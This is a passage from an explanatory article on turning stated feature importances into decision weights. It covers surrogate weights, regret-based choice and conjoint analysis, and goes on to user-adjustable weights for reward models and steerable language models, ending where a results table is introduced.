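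This weakens the argument that people should give only an order because their numbers are unreliable. Unreliable numbers still carry some information about the size of the weights, and in these simulations they had to be very unreliable before that information stopped being useful. But the simulated errors were unbiased, as likely to be too high as too low. If, say, people tend to spread their points too evenly, averaging over many decisions won't cancel the mistake. An order would avoid it, because points spread too evenly still put the features in the right sequence.

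Small errors often leave a ranking unchanged, but if they swap two features, the surrogate weights of both change sharply. If our buyer mistakenly puts comfort before price, the centroid cuts the weight of price from 0.61 to 0.28, and rank-sum cuts it from 0.50 to 0.33. Jia and colleagues still found in simulations that the centroid did better than rank-sum. Like the other simulation results, this one needs checking under different assumptions about the true weights.

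### Choosing without a single set of weights

An analyst can also compare the options over the whole triangle of allowed weights, without using surrogate weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good for all allowed weights and strictly better for some. Neither car dominates the other here, since X is better at one corner and Y is better at the other two.

An option is potentially optimal if at least one allowed set of weights makes it best. Both cars pass this test, but an option can fail it without being dominated. Suppose a third car, Z, scores 0.7 for price, 0.4 for comfort and 0.4 for boot space. At the corners, its values are 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50. Neither X nor Y dominates Z, because Z is better than X at the last corner and better than Y at the first, but no allowed weights make Z better than both.

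The analyst needs a further rule, such as minimax regret, to choose between options that survive such tests. The regret of choosing a car is the value the buyer loses compared with the best car under their true weights. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If only X and Y are available, the largest possible regret is 0.233 for X, when all three features matter equally, and 0.4 for Y, when only price matters, so the rule picks X.

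With Z added, minimax regret picks Z, even though Z can't be the best car for any buyer with this ranking. That is reasonable for someone who wants to limit the worst loss, because Z is never more than 0.2 below the best car. An analyst who first deletes every option that isn't potentially optimal would lose this compromise before applying the rule.

Other rules are based on each car's own range of values. The maximin rule compares the lowest value each car can have and ranks Y first, with 0.5 against 0.433 for X. The central-value rule compares the midpoints of the ranges and ranks X first, with 0.667 against 0.583 for Y. In Sarabando and Dias's simulations, maximin had an average hit rate of 67%, minimax regret 64% and central value 63%, all well below the centroid's 81%. The comparison is not quite fair to these rules, because the true weights followed the distribution that favours the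 centroid. The hit rate also counts tiny and disastrous losses equally, although minimax regret is meant to prevent disastrous ones.

Minimax regret can let an extreme possibility decide the result. Y's regret reaches 0.4 only if comfort and boot space have no value, which seems unlikely for a buyer who chose to rank them. Suppose the buyer agrees, as most people would without much thought, that each feature deserves at least a tenth of the total weight. The corner (1, 0, 0) then moves to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), where X leads by only 0.21. Y's maximum regret is now 0.21, while X's is still 0.233, so minimax regret picks Y instead of X.

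Sarabando and Dias suggest using regret to draw up a shortlist. The analyst first looks for options whose maximum regret is at most 0.10. Only 17% to 44% of their simulated problems had at least one such option, but when they did, the shortlist included the truly best option more than 90% of the time. If there are none, the analyst removes every option that another one nearly dominates, meaning that the other can lose to it by at most 0.10 but can beat it by more than that. This usually removed over three quarters of the options and rarely the best one. Neither step helps with X and Y, because each can beat the other by more than 0.10, so the analyst has to ask the buyer something else.

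### Choosing the next question

With two cars, the analyst could just ask which one the buyer prefers. Questions about the weights are more useful when there are 50 cars, or when the buyer can't easily weigh three differences at once. A good question leaves little possible regret, whatever the answer. The table compares three questions for the original triangle.

| Question about the weights | If yes | If no |
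|---|---|---|
| Is price at most 0.55? | Y, maximum regret 0 | X, maximum regret 0.05 |
| Is price at most 0.50? | Y, maximum regret 0 | X, maximum regret 0.10 |
| Is comfort at least twice boot space? | X, maximum regret 0.18 | X, maximum regret 0.233 |

If the weight of price is at most 0.55, Y is better throughout the remaining set and the buyer needs no further questions. If the weight is higher, X can be at most 0.05 worse, which may be close enough to stop. The third question might leave the maximum regret unchanged, and X remains the recommendation either way.

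Few people could say whether a weight is above 0.55, so the analyst turns the question into a choice between two imaginary cars. The first costs £20,200 and has the worst comfort and the smallest boot. The second costs £30,000 and has the best of both. If value rises evenly as the price falls, £20,200 has a price score of about 0.82. If a buyer prefers the second car, then w₂ + w₃ is at least 0.82 × w₁, and since the weights add up to 1, w₁ is at most 0.55. To test a threshold of 0.50 instead, the analyst would price the first car at £18,000.

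This differs from the information gain that Bıyık and colleagues use for robots. If all the weights in the triangle are equally likely and the buyer makes no mistakes, the first and third questions each yield about 0.97 bits of information about the weights, so information gain rates them almost equally. But only the answer to the first determines which car the buyer should choose. Information gain suits a robot that will face many situations with the same weights, while regret suits a single decision from a known list.

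Decision analysts call this gradual narrowing preference programming. People answer with inequalities or ranges, and after each answer a computer recalculates which options can still be best. Sarabando and Dias cite work by White and Holloway on planning the questions. Their method first determines whether any sequence of questions can lead to a single winner, then selects the best such sequence.

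In computer science, Craig Boutilier and Darius Braziunas developed similar methods that use minimax regret both to recommend an option and to decide what to ask. Searching through every possible question can take too long, so a common shortcut considers only two options, the one with the lowest maximum regret and the rival that could beat it by the most. The system then asks about a weight that affects the gap between them. For our buyer, the current choice is X and the rival is Y, and the gap depends mainly on the weight of price relative to the other two features combined.

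The guarantee on regret holds only if every answer is correct. A buyer who wrongly says that price has a weight of at most 0.55 removes their true weights from the set, and no later answer can bring them back. The system will then report a maximum regret of zero for Y, although the buyer could lose up to 0.4. An analyst can reduce this risk by asking a question again in another form before relying on the answer, or by treating the answers as evidence that may be wrong, as the driving system does.

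### Using a ranking to learn a reward

A system that learns from comparisons could start with a ranking of the features. The simplest way to use the ranking is as a constraint that gives zero probability to all weights that violate the order. For the seven driving features, if all the weights are positive, this leaves one of the 5,040 possible orders. The comparisons would then only have to determine the sizes of the weights.

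Later choices cannot overturn a constraint like this, just as they cannot overturn Allen and colleagues' corrections. If a passenger ranks distance above lane position but keeps choosing trajectories for their lane position, the best-fitting weights will lie on the edge of the allowed region, with the two features weighted equally. A designer could take this as a sign that the ranking and the choices conflict, and have the system ask again.

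A softer version extends the formula for naming the decisive feature. The passenger names the most important feature, then the most important of those that remain, and so on. For the order distance, speed, lane position, the likelihood is

P(order | w) = [exp(βw₁) / (exp(βw₁) + exp(βw₂) + exp(βw₃))] × [exp(βw₂) / (exp(βw₂) + exp(βw₃))]

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of distance, speed and lane position. Take the three candidate passengers from the driving example, with β = 2.5 and a range of one unit for each feature. After the choice of A, naming distance as decisive raised the distance passenger's probability to 0.794. Giving the full order instead raises it to 0.877. Most of the additional gain comes at the expense of the lane passenger, who would be unlikely to put lane position last.

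Like any statement about weights, the ranking has to refer to a stated range. The top-ranked feature is the decisive one here only because every feature differs by one unit.

The ranking could also supply a prior, the system's belief before the first comparison. As in the simulation studies, the designer must choose how to model the weights. Treating all weights in the allowed region as equally likely starts the estimate at the centroid, while assuming separate ratings starts it closer to rank-sum weights. Burk and Nehring's results suggest that the second starting point is safer, at least until the system has enough comparisons that the prior matters little.

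Wojtowicz and colleagues' method could use surrogate weights as a starting point. Its μ penalty would then pull the learned weights towards the surrogate weights instead of the values from the person's feedback. The surrogate weights would first need rescaling, because they add up to 1, while the overall size of weights learned from choices also reflects how consistently the person chooses. A high μ would keep the learned weights close to the surrogate weights, even though the person only ranked the features.

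## Combining stated importance with observed choices in market research

Since the early 1980s, market researchers have tried to correct the weights people say they give to features with evidence from their choices. They usually infer weights through conjoint analysis, in which respondents rate, rank or choose between complete products, such as a laptop with a five-hour battery, a 13-inch screen and a price of $1,000, without being asked how important each feature is. A regression then estimates how much each level of each feature adds to a product's value, which researchers call the level's part-worth. A feature's weight is the gap between its highest and lowest part-worths, so it depends on the range of levels in the study.

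### Too many features for one person to judge

The method needs many answers from each person. A feature with three levels has two unknown part-worths, because the researcher can set the lowest one to zero. Green and Srinivasan, in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (1990), report that the average commercial study had people judge 16 products with eight features at three levels each. That gives only 16 answers for estimating 17 unknowns, including the regression's constant. Green, Krieger and Wind (2001) describe a credit-card study with 12 features and 35 levels, which allow 186,624 different cards. Researchers can pick a small, balanced selection of these, but with 24 unknowns, each person would still have to judge at least 24 cards, each with 12 features.

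People who judge complete products with many features take shortcuts, and the estimated part-worths may then misrepresent their preferences. Green and Srinivasan therefore recommend this method only when there are about six features or fewer.

Self-explicated importance, which respondents state directly, suits longer lists of features. People rate the levels of each feature from 0 to 10 and divide 100 points among the features. The researcher multiplies a level's rating by its feature's points and divides by 10 to get the level's part-worth. If battery life gets 20 points and a battery of 3.5 hours is rated 6, that level has a part-worth of 12. An interviewer can ask all of this in one telephone call.

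Green and Srinivasan list several weaknesses of people's statements about which features matter to them. MBA students ranked salary sixth when researchers asked them what mattered in a job, but conjoint analysis ranked it first. Overlapping features can count twice, as when a car buyer gives points to both fuel consumption and economy. People may also rate a middle level of a feature at 5 just because it is in the middle.

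Adding up people's statements about separate features can also fail to predict what they prefer. Goldberg, Green and Wind (1984), in *Conjoint Analysis of Price Premiums for Hotel Amenities*, retell a story from the psychologist Amos Tversky about a man who wants a basic car. He decides that air conditioning is worth its $375 price, then that power steering and a radio are worth theirs. When he sees the total, he realises that he prefers the basic car. In their own study of more than 40 hotel features, simply adding up people's statements about single amenities failed to predict their preferences for whole packages.

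Conjoint weights are an imperfect standard for judging statements, though. Adding two intermediate prices to a study raised the apparent importance of price by seven percentage points, although the highest and lowest prices stayed the same. The salary result may also have arisen partly because students who were asked about salary in general had a narrower range in mind than the one in the conjoint study.

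### Correcting the statements of a whole group

Paul Green and his colleagues developed hybrid models, which use judgements of complete products to correct the statements. As Goldberg and colleagues describe the basic version, each person first states importances and rates the levels. From these answers, the researcher calculates the stated value U of any product:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_J u_J

Here wⱼ is the stated importance of feature j, and uⱼ is the person's rating of the level that the product has. Each person then judges eight or nine complete products from a larger set of 64 to 256. Different people judge different products, so together they cover the set. The researcher sorts people into groups with similar statements and fits one regression per group:

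Y = a + bU + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_J

Y is the person's judgement of the product, and a is a constant. The coefficient b measures how strongly the statements predict the judgements, and vⱼ is the correction for the product's level of feature j. The full model can also include corrections for pairs of features.

Suppose students divide 100 points among three features of a job and then rate whole jobs from 0 to 100. Each feature has only a good level and a poor one, and the poor level adds nothing. For one group, the regression gives a = 10 and b = 0.5. It also gives a correction of 20 for a high salary, which raises the ratings by that much more than the students' statements imply, and no correction for the other features.

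| | High salary | Good colleagues | Good location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1, stated | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| Student 1, corrected | 0.5 × 20 + 20 = 30 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Student 2, stated | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Student 2, corrected | 0.5 × 10 + 20 = 25 | 25 | 20 |

A job with only a good location beats one with only a high salary by 35 to 20, based on Student 1's statements. The corrected model reverses the order, predicting a rating of 27.5 for the job with the good location and 40 for the one with the high salary.

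Pooling lets the model estimate these corrections from only a few ratings per person. A hundred students who judge eight jobs each provide 800 ratings, although no single student provides enough to estimate a full set of part-worths. But everyone in the group gets the same correction. If student 2 really doesn't care much about salary, the correction makes an accurate statement less accurate. Sorting people by their statements can't prevent this, because a student who is indifferent to salary and one who is embarrassed to mention it give the same answers and end up in the same group.

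This matters less when a company wants to predict its market share than when a robot has to suit one user. *Individualized Hybrid Models for Conjoint Analysis* (1996) compares four hybrid models in an industry study with 15 features. It tests them on individual predictions, market share estimates and other uses of the results, and stresses that how well a model does compared with the others may depend strongly on what it is used for.

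### Correcting each person's own statements

Adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA) uses each person's preferences between products to correct their own statements about which features matter. Richard Johnson developed it at Sawtooth Software, whose program conducts the interview. Respondents first rate the levels and the importance of each feature. The program then shows pairs of partly described products, which typically differ in two or three features, and respondents indicate on a scale which one they prefer and how strongly. After each answer, the program updates the part-worths, which are estimates of how much the respondent values each feature level, and picks the next pair.

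The statements therefore provide the first estimate and influence which questions follow. The program looks for pairs that are almost equal in value according to its current estimates. Like volume removal, this can produce pairs that people find hard to choose between. A respondent who finds two laptops equally attractive can at least say so on ACA's scale, but the answer may still be little more than a guess.

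Errors in the first stage are hard to repair later. Sawtooth Software's *Staying out of Trouble with ACA* warns that the importance question "makes or breaks" the method and can harm the estimates if asked badly, for instance by showing one feature per screen to people who haven't seen the full list. The company's *Customizing the "Importance" Question* adds that people tend to call many features very important, which makes the weights too similar.

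Customised conjoint analysis, which Srinivasan and Park tested in 1997, uses each respondent's statements to find their most important features, then runs a conjoint study with complete products described only by those features. The final model combines the part-worths from that study with the stated values for the full list. Limiting the features keeps the product descriptions short enough to judge, but if a respondent wrongly leaves a feature out of the top group, the conjoint study cannot correct its stated value.

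Bayesian models can use a statement as a prior, to which the person's choices then add evidence. Suppose a statement puts the weight of salary at 20 and the choices put it at 40. If both have a standard error of 10, and the errors are normal and independent, the combined estimate is 30. If the choices are noisier, with a standard error of 20, each estimate counts in proportion to one over its squared error:

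(20/10² + 40/20²) / (1/10² + 1/20²) = 24

Respondents' statements can also constrain the order of the part-worths. By default, Sawtooth's Bayesian version of ACA requires the part-worths to follow the stated order, both among the levels of one feature and among the features, and estimates their sizes from the comparisons. It also pulls each person's estimates towards the average of all respondents. Constraints based on common sense can help too, and they don't require asking respondents anything. According to Green and Srinivasan, researchers in an earlier study predicted significantly more first choices after ruling out implausible part-worths, such as a preference for paying more for the same bank account.

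### Do the combinations predict better?

Researchers usually test these methods by holding back some product judgements and checking how well each method predicts them. Green and Srinivasan combine three such tests, which Green published in 1984, with four by other researchers. The hybrid models predicted better than statements alone in six of the seven cases, but ordinary conjoint analysis with complete products beat the hybrids in five. If two methods were equally good, a given one would win at least six of seven comparisons about 6% of the time and at least five about 23% of the time. The finding that hybrids beat statements alone is therefore better supported than the finding that full conjoint analysis beats hybrids, although these counts don't measure the size of the differences.

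Direct comparisons of stated importance with ordinary conjoint analysis had mixed results. Green summarised three studies in which stated importance predicted worse than conjoint analysis, but two other studies found the opposite, and another found no significant difference. Green and Srinivasan conclude that the two methods predict about equally well.

The early evidence on ACA was less favourable. Two studies found that it predicted slightly worse than ordinary conjoint analysis and took longer. In a third, by Green, Krieger and Agarwal, the statements alone predicted better than ACA and took considerably less time. Sawtooth Software later included some of the changes suggested by critics as optional features in version 4, so these results may not hold for newer versions.

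A Bayesian hybrid from 1983 also brought no major improvement. In Srinivasan and Park's test of customised conjoint analysis, the self-explicated part alone predicted slightly better than the combination, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Collecting the product judgements took extra work and didn't measurably improve the predictions, though the test doesn't show that it made them worse.

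### Asking about importance more carefully

If additional product judgements contribute so little, researchers might do better to improve the statements. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, developed a method that infers the weights entirely from questions about features. It has four steps:

1. The respondent rates the levels of each feature.
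2. The respondent ranks the features, as in swing weighting. With ten or more features, people first split them into a more important and a less important group.
3. The respondent divides 100 points between two features at a time, starting with the three pairs formed by the first, middle and last features in the ranking.
4. The program estimates the weights of these features, fills in the others by assuming equal steps between them, and chooses the next feature to ask about.

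A split of 75 to 25 means that one feature is worth three times as much as the other. The three opening questions overlap, so they can reveal inconsistent answers. If the first feature is worth three times as much as the middle one, and the middle one four times as much as the last, the first should be worth 12 times as much as the last. A regression on the logarithms of the ratios finds the weights that best fit all the answers.

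For the fourth step, the program uses the fact that a feature's weight must lie between those of its neighbours in the ranking. When it fills a gap with equal steps, the largest possible total error is

(W_top − W_bottom) × m / 2

where m is the number of features in the gap. One respondent ranked 12 camera features with resolution first, battery life sixth and video clips last. The first estimates of their weights were 21.36, 8.48 and 0.70. There were four features in the upper gap and five in the lower one, so the possible errors were 25.8 and 19.5. The program therefore went to the upper gap and asked about price, which stood in the middle of it.

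Netzer and Srinivasan tested the method on digital cameras with 12 features and laptops with 14. They randomly assigned people to different methods and had them rank sets of four products. The camera study had 151 usable respondents, who each ranked two sets before answering questions about features. The laptop study had 189, who each ranked two sets before the questions and two after. The table shows how often each method predicted the product a person ranked first. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. "Bayesian" means the estimates also used other respondents' answers.

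| Method | Cameras | Cameras, Bayesian | Laptops | Laptops, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive self-explication | 60.6% | 64.4% | 54.2% | 55.4% |
| Ratings of importance only | 44.9% | | | |
| ACA | 39.8% | 40.8% | 46.2% | 51.1% |
| Fast polyhedral method | 44.0% | 48.0% | | |
| Fixed set of feature comparisons | | | 46.1% | 47.4% |

The fast polyhedral method also adds comparisons of partly described products to the ratings, but uses each answer to narrow the region of possible part-worths. The ratings in the second row came from the same 99 people who used ACA or the fast polyhedral method, so they provide a baseline for judging what the 21 product comparisons added. Predictions from the ratings alone were right for 44.9% of the sets. With the comparisons added, the figure was 41.9% averaged over the two methods, and 44.4% with the Bayesian estimates. Neither is an improvement,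 even though the Bayesian version of ACA applied the stated order as a constraint.

In the camera study, adaptive self-explication did significantly better than every other method. In the laptop study, its lead over ACA shrank from 8 points to about 4 with Bayesian estimates and was no longer significant. In both studies, changing the questions made more difference than changing the statistical method.

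Netzer and Srinivasan attribute about half of the gain for cameras to the ranking. The hit rate was already 51.9% with the ranking and a single comparison between the first and last features, which amounts to using evenly spaced surrogate weights. The other three methods averaged 42.9%. The hit rate reached 60.6% after five comparisons and didn't rise reliably after that. But with about 50 people per group, each hit rate has a standard error of around 5 points, so the estimate of half is rough. The laptop study doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking either, because the group with a fixed set of comparisons had no ranking. The 8-point gap could come from the ranking or from the adaptive choice of questions.

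The rated weights were much more alike than those from the new method, as they would be if people called everything important. To test whether this similarity explained why the ratings predicted poorly, Netzer and Srinivasan exaggerated the differences between the rated weights, but the predictions didn't improve. The new questions must therefore have produced weights that were more accurate as well as more varied, perhaps with the features in a better order.

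All of these predictions concerned hypothetical products, and most respondents were students. Srinivasan has promoted self-explication since the 1980s, and Green promoted his hybrids, so a replication by researchers with no stake in either method would be valuable.

### When product judgements are worth adding

The number of features is the first thing to consider. For about ten or more, Green and Srinivasan advise using people's statements or a hybrid method, and the camera study illustrates why. Its 12 features had 42 levels and so 30 unknown part-worths, too many to determine from 21 product comparisons alone. Each comparison also involved only two or three features, so it could do little to correct the part-worths of the others.

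Adaptive self-explication took about 15 minutes on average, roughly as long as ACA, and would have taken less than 13 minutes with only seven comparisons. Its hit rate peaked at 64.4% after 13 comparisons and fell to 60.6% after 21. Netzer and Srinivasan suspect that respondents got tired, although a drop of this size could easily be chance.

In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, Toubia and colleagues (2003) found in simulations that their method was most promising when people compared products more accurately than they stated importances. No method was best in all situations. Before a large study, researchers could check which kind of answer is more accurate by asking a small group both kinds of question twice, then testing how well each set of answers predicts choices not used in either.

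Product judgements should be most useful when people hesitate to admit what matters to them. Someone who doesn't want to rank salary first can still pick the better-paid of two jobs, because the jobs also differ in other ways. If a whole group understates how much salary matters, Green's pooled correction can recover the missing weight, whereas averaging more people's statements would not remove the error. Few features of cameras and laptops are embarrassing to care about, so the fact that product comparisons didn't improve the camera predictions is weak evidence of whether they would help with jobs, charities or medical care.

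Combining two answers helps less when both contain the same error. Suppose a statement and a set of choices each estimate a weight with a standard error of 10. If the errors are independent, averaging the two reduces the standard error to 7.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 9.5:

10 × √[(1 + 0.8)/2] = 9.5

Errors could be correlated if a respondent who has just called safety very important favours the safer product to stay consistent. A model that assumes independent errors will still give 7.1. In adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA), a mistaken statement also affects both the starting estimate and the choice of questions that might have corrected it.

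Recent work has moved towards shortening product descriptions. Sawtooth Software's *Testing Alternative Partial Profile Conjoint Methods*, which cites work from 2025, uses simulated respondents to compare designs for long feature lists. One design, bespoke choice-based conjoint, tailors the features in the choices to each respondent, much as customised conjoint analysis does. An earlier study favoured this design, and the Sawtooth researcher suspects it had an advantage there because real people, unlike simulated respondents, get overloaded and tired. A design that uses ten randomly chosen features produced an unexpected result in the simulation, but the researcher doubts it would work as well with people and plans to test this. Until someone does, the camera and laptop studies remain more informative because they used real respondents.

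## Letting users set the weights of a reward model or assistant

Market researchers treat a stated importance as evidence, and correct it when the respondent's choices suggest otherwise. When a user sets how much weight a language model gives each feature, the system follows the weights as instructions and doesn't check whether they suit the user. If they don't, the user has to notice from the output.

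### Choosing among finished answers

A developer can start with a reward model that rates each feature separately and let the user set how much each rating counts toward the total. The simplest system writes several answers and shows the one with the highest total. In this invented example, the system has written three summaries of a long report.

| Summary | Accuracy | Brevity | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
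|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Short | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

With so few candidates, users have only coarse control over the answer. Lowering the weight of accuracy from 1 to 0.7 changes nothing, but lowering it further to 0.6 replaces the long summary with the medium one. There can also be answers that no positive weights would select. If the medium summary scored 6 and 5, it would be one of these, even though it would still be more accurate than the short one and briefer than the long one. Car Z was a similar compromise, since it could never be the best car for any buyer with the given ranking.

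Writing many candidates for every question is also expensive, so developers have looked for ways to make a model follow the weights directly.

### Training the model to accept a setting

SteerLM, an early method, lets users request target values for features of an answer, such as a helpfulness of 4 and a verbosity of 1. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, developers first train a model to predict people's ratings of these features and use it to rate many existing answers. They then train the language model on those answers, with the ratings in the input. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that this procedure doesn't force the answer to have the requested values. Its revised version samples several answers from the original model and uses them to train a new one that matches the request more closely.

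Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, also put reward values into the prompt and trained on examples alone, which took about 10% of the computing time of reinforcement learning with several rewards. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) did something similar with scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

In directional preference alignment, the user states weights instead of target values. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, trained a model this way for helpfulness and verbosity. In the main training rounds, they repeated these steps:

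1. Draw five random pairs of weights for each prompt.
2. Have the current model write 16 answers for each pair.
3. Score the answers with the reward model and keep the one with the highest weighted sum.
4. Train the model on the kept answers, with the weights written into its instructions.

The search through many candidates therefore happens during training, and the finished model writes only one answer. A user can set helpfulness to 0.8 and verbosity to −0.6, where the negative weight favors shorter answers. In this method, the squares of the weights add up to 1.

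On 2,000 test prompts, the model achieved a better combination of the two scores than SteerLM or a model trained on ordinary comparisons. But the scores came from the same reward model that had selected the training answers. When GPT-4-turbo judged the answers on another benchmark, the new model still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with the one trained on comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the two judges have different preferences.

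### Mixing models and mixing predictions

Developers can also train one model per feature and combine them when the user states the weights. *Rewarded soups* (2023) takes a weighted average of the models' parameters, the billions of numbers each model learns in training. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each parameter of the combined model is 0.7 times its value in the first model plus 0.3 times its value in the second. Combining the models requires no further training, but Wang, Lin and colleagues object that the developer has to store a model for every feature and calculate a new combination for every set of weights.

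A system can also apply the user's weights while generating text. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) combines these probabilities from several single-purpose models at each step, according to the user's weights. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) mixes two versions of one model, from before and after preference training, with a single adjustable number. Running two models takes twice the time and memory of running one.

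### What followed in 2025 and 2026

More recent work tries to avoid needing a collection of models or repeated training. *One Model for All* (2026) trains a single model once for a range of preferences. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged. Each feature has its own reward model, which scores the text token by token, and the user's weights set how much each score counts.

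Activation steering also leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It adds a fixed vector to the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, and the user sets how large the addition is. In *From Black Box to Controller*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a related method, amplifying selected internal features to adjust sentiment, toxicity, stance and politeness. *Steerable by Design* (2026) prepares a model for steering signals from its earliest training, then fine-tunes it on answers steered in random directions.

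Users can also replace the numbers with a written principle. *RewardAnything* (2025) trains a reward model on sets of answers whose ranking depends on the accompanying principle. The model takes a principle as input, reasons about the answers, and then scores and ranks them. It is meant to follow principles that weren't in its training data.

A principle can express preferences that a weighted sum can't, such as "be brief unless the question is about medication". Principles suit people who would answer "it depends" when asked for a weight. But users can't finely adjust a principle, and they have to trust how the model interprets "brief".

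Other recent systems don't ask users to set the weights. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) infers suitable weights from each prompt, and *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) trains a reward model to write its own principles. This saves users effort, but it brings back the problem of guessing what they want.

### When a weight of 0.3 outweighs 0.7

Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and warmth a weight of 0.3. Across the answers the model might write, the accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the warmth scores one of 1.5. The influence of each feature is its weight times its standard deviation:

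- Accuracy: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35
- Warmth: 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45

If one answer is a standard deviation more accurate and another is a standard deviation warmer, the warmer one gets the higher total. If the two scores vary independently, warmth accounts for 62% of the variation in the total, even though the user ranked warmth second.

Dividing each score by its standard deviation before applying the weights restores influences of 0.7 and 0.3. To get the same result with the original scores, the user would have to enter 0.875 and 0.125, which they could not work out without knowing the standard deviations.

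Whether the original result is a mistake depends on what the user meant by the weights. The warmer answer should win if 0.7 and 0.3 mean that one point of accuracy is worth 2.3 points of warmth, but not if they describe how much each feature should influence the choice. As in swing weighting, each weight needs a stated range for its feature.

If all the answers to a question are almost equally accurate, standardising turns trivial differences in accuracy into large ones, because it divides by a tiny standard deviation. A designer can reduce this problem by calculating the standard deviations over many different prompts.

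The same imbalance can arise when developers train a model on several rewards. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The method adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages each answer. *Decomposer* (2026), which applies such training to sheet music, notes that the rewards with the largest variance can dominate regardless of the intended weights.

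*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a different problem, which occurs when rewards conflict. If the more accurate answers are less concise, the answers' total rewards may be nearly equal. Dividing by the small standard deviation of these totals then magnifies the remaining noise.

*GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward separately before adding them, and *MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalises the rewards to prevent imbalances of scale. Separate standardisation also preserves information that GRPO loses by standardising the total. Suppose a group has two answers, and the better one earns one reward point while the other earns none. GRPO converts the totals of 1 and 0 to +1 and −1. If the better answer earns two different rewards, the totals are 2 and 0, but GRPO still converts them to +1 and −1, so meeting both goals gets no more credit than meeting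 one. Standardising each reward before adding them gives +2 and −2. *GDPO* then rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps this difference.

### Features that rise and fall together

Even when scores have equal standard deviations, correlations between them can make the weights misleading. Wang, Lin and colleagues note that helpfulness and verbosity scores are positively correlated, so a model trained only for helpfulness also becomes wordier. To illustrate the size of this effect, the table uses an invented correlation of 0.6 and equal standard deviations. It shows how much each score is expected to change, in standard deviations, when the system picks an answer whose total is one standard deviation above average.

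| Weights (helpfulness, verbosity) | Change in helpfulness | Change in verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | +1.00 | +0.60 |
| 0.95, −0.31 | +0.95 | +0.32 |
| 0.8, −0.6 | +0.68 | −0.18 |
| 0.71, −0.71 | +0.45 | −0.45 |

In the second row, the user asks for less verbosity but still gets longer answers than average. To keep the length the same, the weight of verbosity has to be −0.6 times that of helpfulness. A user who sees only the two numbers might think the control is broken. An interface could prevent this by showing the predicted change in each feature next to the sliders.

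### Requests that a model can't meet

Users can ask for a combination of values that no response could have. Wang, Lin and colleagues give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Such a summary may not exist, because a useful one takes more than a few words, and they warn that SteerLM may respond unpredictably to the request. To avoid this problem in their tests, they paired each level of verbosity they chose with the highest helpfulness found at that level in the data. Ordinary users wouldn't know what that maximum is.

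Weights avoid this problem because the user requests only the best available trade-off. However, a user may enter weights that the model was not trained on. In directional preference alignment, training covered settings from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71). The setting (0.6, −0.8) is outside that range, and so is any setting that gives verbosity a positive weight to get longer answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues deliberately left out positive verbosity weights because training for helpfulness already lengthens the answers. They report no tests outside the range, so a careful designer would limit the slider to that range. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) instead tries to make a trained model handle shifted preferences better by drawing on neighbouring settings when it generates an answer.

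### How far the output moves

*MATO* (2026) tests how well weights control a model's answers by shifting weight from helpfulness to humour in steps of 0.2. Models trained to accept weights produced a smooth series of trade-offs, but their answers scored lower overall than those of methods that need no training. Writing the weights into an ordinary prompt gave high scores but unevenly spaced trade-offs, so the effect of each step was unpredictable. *MATO*'s own method combines the predictions for each preference as the model writes. It scored higher and spaced the trade-offs more evenly than the other methods that need no training.

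Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, turn phrases in a prompt into sliders. At each step, their system compares the probability of every token with and without a phrase such as "friendly":

log P_λ(token) = log P_without(token) + λ × [log P_with(token) − log P_without(token)]

At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 the model follows it as it would in an ordinary prompt. If "friendly" triples the probability of starting an email with "Hey" at λ = 1, it multiplies that probability by nine at λ = 2, before the system rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With several sliders, the system adds their effects.

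Zhang and colleagues compared this with prompts that name a level, such as "formality: 2/7". A language model rated how strongly the output showed each feature, also from 1 to 7. For each one-point increase in the requested level, the rating rose by an average of 0.61 with their method and 0.32 with the numbered prompts, where perfect control would give 1. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters, with a kappa of 0.41.

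The figure of 0.61 comes from a test of λ values from −10 to 10, so it doesn't describe the slider people used, which runs only from 0 to 3 because the effect levelled off at about 3.3. If the seven test levels were evenly spaced, they were 3.3 apart, and the whole slider covers less than one step.

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, measured how steering towards one feature affects the others. They steered answers about climate policy towards one of four values, such as social justice or accuracy, using directions that overlap inside the model. If two directions have an overlap of 0.7, pushing by 1 along the first also moves the model by 0.7 along the second. Their correction pushes by 1.96 along the first and −1.37 along the second, so the model moves by exactly 1 along the first and 0 along the second.

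Judges then compared steered answers with unsteered ones. The table shows how often they found that the steered answer emphasized a value more, so 50% means no change.

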